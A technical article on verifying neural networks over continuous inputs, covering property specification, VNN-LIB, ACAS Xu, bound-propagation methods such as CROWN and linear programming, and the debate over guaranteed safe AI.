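# Verifying neural networks over continuous inputs: formal proof, coverage analysis and fault injection

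## Why a network cannot be tested on every input

In neural network verification, a branch of computer science, researchers try to prove statements about the outputs of a trained neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Such networks are used to read handwritten digits, recognise objects in camera images and, in one much-studied case, advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

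Ordinary testing runs the network on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Each test shows only whether the network is right on that one input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) begins its case for formal proof with this limitation. Most networks take real-valued inputs, such as a distance in metres or the brightness of a pixel, and there are infinitely many values between any two of them. Anyone vouching for the network must therefore either reason about infinitely many inputs at once or accept evidence weaker than proof. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from the testing of digital circuits and software, where the tester has a finite list to work through.

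### What a network computes

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases. The most important activation function in verification is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Without an activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. With ReLU, the network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges.

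Take as an example network one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The network has six weights, five equal to 1 and one equal to −1, and no biases. For the input (0.5, −0.25), the first neuron gives 0.25, the second gives 0.75, and y is 1. When both neurons are positive, the x₂ terms cancel and y = 2x₁. The output is x₁ + x₂ when only the first is positive, x₁ − x₂ when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. None of these formulas exceeds 2 on the square, and y equals 2 along the whole edge x₁ = 1. If the system around the network requires y to be at most 2.5, the network meets that requirement everywhere on the square, with a margin of at least 0.5.

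Flipping the sign of x₂ in the second neuron makes both neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so y = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 4 at the corner (1, 1). A computer stores the sign of a number in a single bit, so one flipped bit in memory can cause this fault. The faulty network exceeds the limit wherever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.25, a triangle that covers about 7% of the square. A tester who checked only the limit would not detect the fault with inputs from the other 93%.

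### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

A property is a claim that the network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a continuous set, called the input region. In symbols, it is ∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)), where f is the network, X the input region and ψ the condition. For the example network, X is the square and ψ is the condition y ≤ 2.5. The most studied property is local robustness, which requires a classifier's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a given distance of one input.

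A counterexample is an input in the region that violates the property, such as (1, 1) for the faulty variant. One counterexample refutes a property, but passed tests may not prove it, no matter how many there are. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample. In practice, it searches for an x in X that violates ψ, and if it can show that no such x exists, it has proved the property.

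A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) require a complete verifier only to return "true" for every true property. They point out that a simple search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense but not sound.

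Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set. If the whole set satisfies the condition, so do the real outputs, but if some of it does not, the violations may all be at points the network never outputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) starts from this weakness.

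*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the scoring in an annual contest among verifiers. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running it through the network. This check takes one run, but a single run can't establish that no counterexample exists.

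### The finite lists of circuits and programs

A digital circuit carries only 0s and 1s, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, but testing them all is impractical even for modest circuits. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them at ten billion a second would take 58 years. Hardware engineers therefore list faults instead of inputs. As Malaiya (2020) explains in the lecture notes *Fault Modeling*, the physical defects that can spoil a chip are also unlimited in variety, and a fault model replaces them with a definite set of assumed faults.

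The classic fault model is the single stuck-at fault, in which exactly one line of the circuit is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. A circuit with n lines has at most 2n such faults. If any number of lines may be stuck at the same time, each line has three possible states (working, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1), and the count rises to 3ⁿ − 1, which for 1,000 lines is about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷⁷. The single-fault assumption keeps the list short, and Malaiya adds that it misses little, because a test set that detects all single faults will also detect almost all multiple faults.

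Fault coverage is the share of the listed faults that a test set detects. *Defect and Faults*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives the example of a gate with two inputs, A and B, and an output Z that is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each of these three lines can be stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, which gives six faults. The test A = 0, B = 1 detects two of them, A stuck at 1 and Z stuck at 0, for a coverage of 33%. Adding the test A = 1, B = 1 detects three more and raises coverage to 83%. The test A = 1, B = 0 detects the last fault, B stuck at 1, so the fourth input combination is unnecessary. Even full coverage excludes faults that the fault model does not describe, such as two wires shorted together or a gate that switches too late.

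Software has no formal fault model of this kind, and Malaiya names test coverage as the closest thing to one. Here too, the tester works from a finite list of program parts, such as statements, branches or the individual conditions used in modified condition/decision coverage, and reports what share of them the tests exercised.

Code coverage does not help much with a neural network. The program for the example network is a handful of multiplications and additions with two calls to ReLU, and a single input runs practically all of it. The network's behaviour depends on the weights and the inputs. The six stored weights have 32 bits each, which gives a finite list of 192 possible single-bit flips. Input errors cannot be listed this way, because a sensor reading can be wrong by 0.1, by 0.01 or by any amount in between. Fault coverage over such errors would therefore have no finite total to divide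 by.

### Counting points in a continuous region

Cutting the region into cells and testing one point in each takes too many tests when a network has many inputs. If each input ranges from −1 to 1 and cells are 0.5 wide, each range splits into four, and a region with d inputs splits into 4ᵈ cells. That makes 16 test points for two inputs and 1,024 for five. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 inputs, and 4⁷⁸⁴ is about 10⁴⁷². Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ, or about 10²³⁶ for the image.

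Even a grid small enough to run proves nothing about the inputs between its points. Dividing the square into four cells of width 1 and testing the faulty variant at their centres gives an output of 2 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0 at the other three, so a network whose true maximum is 4 passes every test. The finer grid of 16 cells catches the fault at only one centre, (0.75, 0.75), where the output is 3; the other fifteen give 2 or less. A network with a narrower spike would pass on that grid too. Programs that follow the network's slope towards a misclassified input may find one efficiently, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, as Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) note in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

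A bound on how fast a network's output can change limits what the output can be between tested points. A Lipschitz constant is a number K such that moving the input by a distance δ changes the output by at most K·δ. Ruan and colleagues show that feedforward networks with the usual layers have such a constant, and use it to bound the output between samples. If a network with one input gives w(a) and w(b) at two neighbouring samples a < b, its output between them cannot fall below (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2. Their algorithm takes its next sample where this lower bound is lowest, and stops once the bound is close enough to the lowest output found so far. For several inputs it nests one such search inside another, so each added input multiplies the work.

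For the example network, K = 4 is a valid constant when distance is measured as the larger of the two input changes. If neither input changes by more than δ, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 2δ. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the sum of the two neurons changes by at most 4δ. Every point of the square lies within 0.25 of the centre of one of the 16 cells, and the largest output at those centres is 1.5. Hence y ≤ 1.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5 everywhere in the square, so the sixteen tests are enough for a proof, but with no margin. Four cells would not be enough, because the same calculation gives a bound of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

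Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, prove that the lowest output on a uniform grid differs from the true minimum by at most K times the distance from the centre of a cell to its corner, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

A smaller constant reduces the number of tests needed. The four formulas for y show that the smallest valid constant for the example network is 2. With K = 2, a single test at the centre of the square, where y is 0, proves y ≤ 2. But finding a network's smallest constant is NP-hard, as *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finding it here required a complete description of the network's pieces, which also gives the maximum of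 y directly.

### Inputs that really are finite

A computer approximates real numbers with floating-point numbers, each stored in a fixed number of bits, so a network has a finite number of possible inputs. Testing them all is practical only when the network takes about one number as input. About 2.1 billion different 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1. At a billion runs a second, a complete test would take about two seconds for a network with one such input and about 144 years for a network with two.

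A designer can reduce the number of cases to test by changing the system. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) does this for networks modelled on those in ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks compress a two-gigabyte table of manoeuvre scores. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Jia and Rinard add a step before the network that rounds every input to the nearest value in the original table. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, only 860,672 combinations remain. A single processor core ran their larger network, which has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons, on all of them in 0.866 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the inside of the network, needed 171 seconds and several cores to check a single property.

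This kind of enumeration can also run on the implementation that will fly, so it accounts for that implementation's arithmetic errors. However, the result holds only for the network together with its rounding step, so the aircraft has to carry both. Enumeration is practical only when the number of inputs is small. Rounding every pixel of the digit image to black or white would still leave about 10²³⁶ images, too many to test.

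### Four kinds of evidence

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods available for networks with more than a few inputs into verification, which is formal or statistical, and testing, which includes the question of when a set of tests is adequate. A formal proof establishes that the property holds at every point of the region, if a verifier can complete it. A sampling guarantee uses randomly drawn inputs to bound how often the property fails, at a stated level of confidence. Test coverage measures which parts of the network a set of tests has exercised, but not what the network does on other inputs. Fault injection, which comes from hardware engineering, means damaging the network or its inputs on purpose and recording the effect. In the example network, the flipped sign raises the maximum output from 2 to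 4.

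## Stating the property and the region of inputs

Before anyone can prove a property, someone has to write it as a formula. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form:

∀x ∈ ℝᵐ: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

Here m is the number of inputs. P is the precondition, which describes the input region, and Q is the postcondition, which the output must satisfy. Engineers choose P and Q, and a verifier cannot check whether they chose well.

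### Local robustness

A local robustness property needs a measure of distance. In the L∞ norm, the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. In the L2 norm, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. The inputs within a perturbation radius ε of a given input therefore form a box in L∞ and a round ball in L2. For a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, the L∞ property for an image x⁰ of class c is:

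(|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) ⇒ (f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j)

The L2 version replaces the precondition with Σᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ)² ≤ ε².

The choice of norm can decide whether the property holds. Suppose a system sounds an alarm whenever the example network's output is at least 0.2. At the input (0, 0.5) the output is 0.5, so the alarm sounds. In the box around this point with ε = 0.2, only the first neuron is ever positive, so y = x₁ + x₂. At the corner (−0.2, 0.3) the output drops to 0.1 and the alarm does not sound, which refutes the L∞ property. That corner is outside the L2 ball because its Euclidean distance from the centre is 0.28. Inside the ball, y never falls below 0.5 − 0.2√2, or about 0.22, so the L2 property holds.

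The difference grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a common set of small test images, has 3,072 input values, and the corners of an L∞ box in that space are about 55 times as far from the centre as its faces. One set of problems in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report uses these images with an L∞ radius of 1/255, so each colour value may rise or fall by at most 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest.

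### ACAS Xu: properties in physical units

The inputs of the ACAS Xu networks are physical quantities, so an engineer can write preconditions about real encounters between aircraft. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network gives a score to five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Property 3 of the standard set of ten is:

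1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

ρ is the distance to the other aircraft in feet, θ is its direction relative to the aircraft's own heading, and ψ is the other aircraft's heading relative to that same heading. The angles are in radians and the two speeds in feet per second. The other aircraft is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and is flying almost directly towards the first. The two approach each other at 1,900 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. The property forbids the network to advise that there is no conflict. It allows all four turns, including one in the wrong direction.

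A property can also be too strict. Property 2 requires that, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst advisory. The researchers who wrote the ten properties found counterexamples to this one in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and can do so even when the other aircraft is far away.

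### If-then properties and monotonicity

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Each takes between 400 and 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from several successive time steps. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the company wants some of its properties to hold over given input ranges:

(aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every input i) ⇒ L ≤ f(x) ≤ U

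This "if-then" property requires the estimated life to lie between L and U whenever every reading lies in its range. Others are robustness properties, which allow 2 to 16 of the readings to vary by 5% to 40%.

A monotonicity property compares two inputs. If some readings rise as the component wears, a higher value of those readings should never produce a longer estimated life:

(x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for the wear readings, x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the rest) ⇒ f(x′) ≤ f(x)

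The Collins properties keep x fixed at a point from the test data and shift the readings by 5% to 20%. Because f(x) is then a known number, the property is just an upper bound on f(x′). If x may vary too, the verifier has to analyze two runs of the network at once. In the example network, raising x₁ while x₂ stays the same never lowers y, because it raises the input of both neurons. Raising x₂ can lower y. For example, when x₁ is 0, raising x₂ from −0.5 to 0 lowers y from 0.5 to 0.

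### Properties over the whole state space

Cersyve, another of the competition's problem sets, covers control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of the system. Here the precondition admits every state within fixed bounds. The network to verify includes a safety certificate, a function B that marks a state s as safe when, for instance, B(s) ≤ 0. The certificate must satisfy two conditions for every s:

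B(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ s satisfies the safety constraint

B(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ B(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is the next state under the controller

If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays in marked states and never breaks the constraint. The proof covers all states, not just those near recorded data. But s′ comes from a mathematical model of how the system moves, so the result applies to the real machine only if that model is accurate enough.

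### Writing the property for a verifier

Most verifiers read properties in a common language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample: it combines the precondition with the negation of the postcondition. If no input satisfies both, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. For the example network and its limit of 2.5, the main part of the file in version 2.0 is:

```
(declare-network f
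  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line of the query states the violation. A classifier violates robustness if at least one other class scores at least as high as the right one, so the query joins the comparisons with "or". ACAS Xu property 3 is violated when "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories, so the query joins those four comparisons with "and".

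This translation is easy to get wrong. If the author forgets the negation and writes Y[0] ≤ 2.5, the verifier will return an ordinary, harmless input as a "counterexample". A contradictory precondition is more dangerous because the verifier then reports the property as proved whatever the network does. For example, if a typo requires x₁ to be both above 1 and below −1, no input qualifies and the query is unsatisfiable. Running the query once without its output condition catches this error, because the verifier should easily find an input if the precondition is consistent.

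*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains why the original VNN-LIB language needed replacing. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of it. It also didn't define precisely what a query meant, so no one could prove that a tool interpreted queries correctly. Finally, it allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one file, so the file they verified differed from the files they deployed.

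Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a formal definition of meaning. Roy and colleagues encoded both in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A query can now refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. The author of a query can declare that two networks are the same, as a monotonicity property requires, or that they have the same structure but different weights, for example after retraining or after storing the weights with fewer bits. The verifier can then reuse results from one network when it analyses the other.

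Authors must also state the type of number. In the example, the word "real" means the verifier may treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though a computer will round when running it. Roy and colleagues made this permission explicit because many verifiers already relied on it implicitly.

Most of the competition's problems still exist in both versions, but four of the thirty problem sets in 2026 came only in version 2.0, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. Version 2.0 offers only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or", so a property of a power grid that involves sines and cosines still has to go into the network itself, as the designers of one problem set did under version 1.0.

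### When no formula describes the input

An engineer can write "an aircraft straight ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody has written a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. A formula like that, if a computer could evaluate it, would leave little need for a network to recognise pedestrians. Without one, vision researchers usually take a test image that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout a small region around it.

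A proof of this kind may not cover even a slight camera movement. If the movement shifts a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel, pixels along the edge may change by as much as 255 brightness steps, far outside a box that allows a change of one. The proof also covers only the regions around images someone selected. The competition's problem set for TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, uses 200 test images, and proving the property for all of them would establish nothing about a photograph outside those regions. Enlarging the region eventually makes the property false for a good network, because the region then includes images that show something else.

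For safeNLP, a set of verification problems for text classifiers, researchers generated variations of a sentence that preserve its meaning, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box. The box may leave out rewordings that the researchers didn't generate, and it contains points that don't correspond to any sentence.

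### Camera motion and generated images

One alternative is to describe a physical change and calculate which images it produces. MetaRoom, a set of problems about recognising indoor objects, uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of each scene to calculate how the image changes as the camera moves forward or turns. The competition version uses the lowest and highest values of each pixel during the movement as the bounds of a box. The box contains every image the calculation produces, but also many combinations of pixel values that no camera position would give. A proof for the box is therefore valid for the movement, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible images.

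The region has a clear physical meaning, but it is tiny. Ladner and colleagues give example radii of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. At the first radius, covering one centimetre of camera movement would take 500 proofs for a single view of a single object.

A generative network, which turns a few numbers into an image, can cover a wider range of scenes. The cGAN problem set uses one trained to draw the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. The network's five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The image goes to a second network that estimates the distance, and the verifier treats the pair as a single network with five inputs. The property is that, for distances in a small range, the estimate stays in a slightly wider range with the same centre.

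LinearizeNN applies the same method to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. A simple linear formula approximates the controller in each part of the input space, and the verifier must prove that the network stays close to it:

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

A and b define the linear formula, and l and u are the permitted errors. An engineer can then use the formula and its error margins to study how the aircraft will move.

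These properties are closer to what an engineer wants to know than robustness within a ball around one photograph, but they depend on the generative network. If it never generates fog, a proof over all its images doesn't cover fog. If it shows the vehicle at 20 metres when the input distance is 25, the specification is wrong, and a distance estimator trained alongside it may repeat the error. Researchers can compare the generated images with real ones, but only on a finite sample, so the claim that the proof applies to real driving remains empirical.

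### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a programme to extend formal guarantees from single networks with narrow tasks to general AI systems. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The guarantee covers the world only as the model describes it, just as a proof about generated images covers only the images the generator can produce.

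Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the outcomes that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving the effects of an AI system's actions, and even with such rules a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that scientists don't yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does and that the calculations would involve quantum chemistry. He thinks such proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because developers who built only verified software would lose out to those who build general systems.

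Defenders of the programme accept many of the practical objections, including that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But they expect AI to become much better at mathematics and adversaries to become strong enough to make weaker safeguards inadequate. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes avoiding the hardest proof. Developers would use a powerful network to discover an algorithm, then have an AI system write it as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by a person. They would deploy this code instead of the network. A checker of about 300 lines can confirm the proof, even if finding it is very hard.

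Tegmark reports that AI systems could prove 96% of a set of existing programs correct, up from 68% a year earlier. When they had to write both the program and the proof, they succeeded in 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He expected these rates to rise. In another talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated process extracted the algorithm as Python code, and his group then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. In the same talk, he argues that governments should ban general AI systems that lack quantitative safety bounds, as they do with drugs.

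These results weaken the objection that proofs are too laborious, but they do much less to answer the objection about specifications, because a person still has to write down what the code should do. Addition and many other software tasks have exact definitions, but "recognise a pedestrian" and "do no serious harm" do not. Tegmark only conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge as code.

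Chip designers have used formal proof for decades. They prove the correctness of smaller parts that have exact definitions, such as a division circuit, and run randomised simulations on the larger design.

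## Proving bounds on the output over a region

To prove that the example network's output never exceeds 2.5, a verifier must find an upper bound on y over the whole square that is at most 2.5. The true maximum, 2, is one such bound, but finding the exact maximum of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Many verifiers therefore compute an overestimate from a relaxation, a simpler set or function that encloses the network's true behaviour. A closer-fitting relaxation gives a tighter bound but usually takes longer to compute.

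### Interval propagation

The simplest relaxation gives each neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. The verifier works through the layers in order. To find the highest total a neuron can receive, it multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of its input and each negative weight by the lowest, then adds the results. For the lowest total, it does the opposite. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the range.

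In the example network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 2, and y is between 0 and 4. But y can't reach 4, because both neurons would have to output 2 at the same input, which would require x₂ to be 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other. The interval calculation still gives 4 as the upper bound because it treats the two outputs as independent, although both depend on the same x₂.

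The Lipschitz constant of 4 calculated earlier gives the same bound, since y is 0 at the centre of the square and neither input can move more than 1 from there. That constant is the product of the two layers' norms, which are both 2 here. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) warn in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that norm bounds can be very loose because they don't use the special shape of ReLU.

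Interval propagation takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once. However, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the error tends to grow with depth.

### Zonotopes

With a zonotope, the verifier can track which neurons depend on the same input. It writes each input as its central value plus an error term between −1 and 1, scaled to the size of the region. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the two neurons receive e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. If a later neuron adds these totals, e₂ correctly cancels.

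ReLU causes difficulty only at unstable neurons, whose total z can be positive or negative within the region. At every other neuron, ReLU either copies the total or returns 0. For an unstable neuron with z between l and u, the verifier encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a band between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), and adds a new error term for the position within the band. Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the slope is 1/2:

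h₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2

h₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2

y = 1 + e₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2

The output therefore lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than the interval's 4, but the lower bound is looser than the interval's 0 because the band extends below zero. A verifier can compute both sets of bounds and keep the tighter one at each end. Computing the zonotope takes only one pass through the network, but each neuron has a coefficient for every input and for every unstable neuron in earlier layers.

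### CROWN and DeepPoly

Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN, which encloses ReLU between two lines that need not be parallel. DeepPoly, another verifier, uses the same kind of bounds. For an unstable neuron they are:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

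The verifier then works backwards from the output, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. It rewrites the result in terms of the layer before and repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain. In the example, both weights are 1 and both upper lines are z/2 + 1:

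y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The last step needs no search. If the inputs lie within a distance ε of x⁰ in the Lp norm, the largest value of a linear function a·x + b is:

a·x⁰ + b + ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an L∞ box and the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients for an L2 ball. The formula for the smallest value is the same except for a minus sign before ε.

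If no neuron is unstable over the region, every replacement is exact. The alarm example has none, so the formula gives the true minima found earlier, 0.1 for the box and about 0.22 for the ball. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, CROWN uses chords and tangents of the curve as its bounding lines.

The two lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first bound every neuron in the earlier layers, treating each one as the output. The work therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The perturbation radius they could prove safe was up to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that used parallel lines.

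### Tuning the lower slope

CROWN sets α by a rule of thumb: 1 if the neuron's range is mostly positive and 0 if it is mostly negative. The best choice depends on the region and on the rest of the network. In the example, the lower bound is:

y ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂)

Over the whole square, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −2 times the larger slope. Slopes of 1 give y ≥ −2, while slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. Over the strip where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, slopes of 0 still give only y ≥ 0, but slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1, the exact minimum there.

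α-CROWN, the method in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far. Each step repeats the backward computation, which graphics processors handle efficiently.

Tuning α doesn't help prove y ≤ 2.5. Both output weights are positive, so the upper bound uses only the upper lines and doesn't depend on α. α-CROWN therefore also gives an upper bound of 3.

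### Linear programming

A linear programme finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. For an unstable neuron with output h, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which form a triangle around the graph of ReLU. CROWN can use only one lower line for each neuron, whereas a linear programme can use both lower sides of the triangle.

Xu and colleagues explain that α-CROWN with the best slopes reaches the same bound as the linear programme if both use the same l and u for each neuron. It can also reach a tighter bound, because it can tune the slopes that determine l and u at the same time, while an ordinary linear programme takes l and u as given. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also describes α-CROWN's bounds as competitive with those of linear programming. A general-purpose linear programming solver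 is slower than α-CROWN and harder to run in parallel on a graphics processor.

The triangle is the tightest convex shape that encloses one ReLU as a function of its own total z, but the linear programme still gives only y ≤ 3 for the example. At the input (1, 0), both totals are 1, and the triangle lets each neuron output up to 1.5 instead of 1. At (1, 1), one total is 2, where the upper line is exact, and the other is 0, where the line allows an output of 1 instead of 0. At both inputs, the allowed outputs can sum to 3, although the real output is 2.

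The loss of precision comes from treating the neurons separately. Each total can reach 2, but |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is never more than 2 on the square, so when one total is near 2 the other must be close to 0. A joint relaxation of both neurons can include the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which proves y ≤ 2.

### What a loose bound means

An upper bound of 3 proves the requirement y ≤ 3.2. It leaves y ≤ 2.5 undecided because the output's true maximum may be lower than the bound, so the verifier must return "unknown" rather than "unsafe". The network violates y ≤ 1.9, but the bound can't show this either. Showing it takes a counterexample, such as the input (1, 0), where the output is 2.

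Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) note in *E-Globe* that a relaxation also does not show how far its bound is from the true optimum. The network's output at an actual input limits how large that gap can be. Since the output is 2 at (1, 0) and the relaxation proves that it never exceeds 3, the maximum is between 2 and 3. Li and colleagues search for such inputs with an optimiser that represents every ReLU exactly, so each solution is an actual input paired with the network's true output. On images of digits and small photographs, this search came closer to the worst case than projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the network's slope.

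### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied how much a better algorithm could tighten the bounds while still relaxing each neuron separately. They showed that zonotopes, CROWN, DeepPoly and several other methods fit one framework, and that for ReLU networks none of them can give tighter bounds than the triangle linear programme when it uses the best ranges it can compute for every neuron.

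They then computed that best result by solving two linear programmes for every hidden neuron, one for its lowest total and one for its highest, and then one for each wrong answer the classifier might give. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

They measured the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or could get wrong after a perturbation of at most ε. Each successful attack is a real error, so attacks give a lower bound. Counting every image without a proof as a possible error gives an upper bound. The results below, in percent, are for handwritten digits and networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time, so most of its results are ranges.

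| Training | ε | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best linear programme | Faster greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The second row is the clearest evidence for a barrier. The exact solver showed that at most 5.78% of the images were vulnerable, but the best linear programme could not prove robustness for 10.04%. So more than 4% of the test images were robust but could not be proved robust by any method in the framework. The barrier mattered much less for the network in the last row, whose training had made it suitable for this kind of proof.

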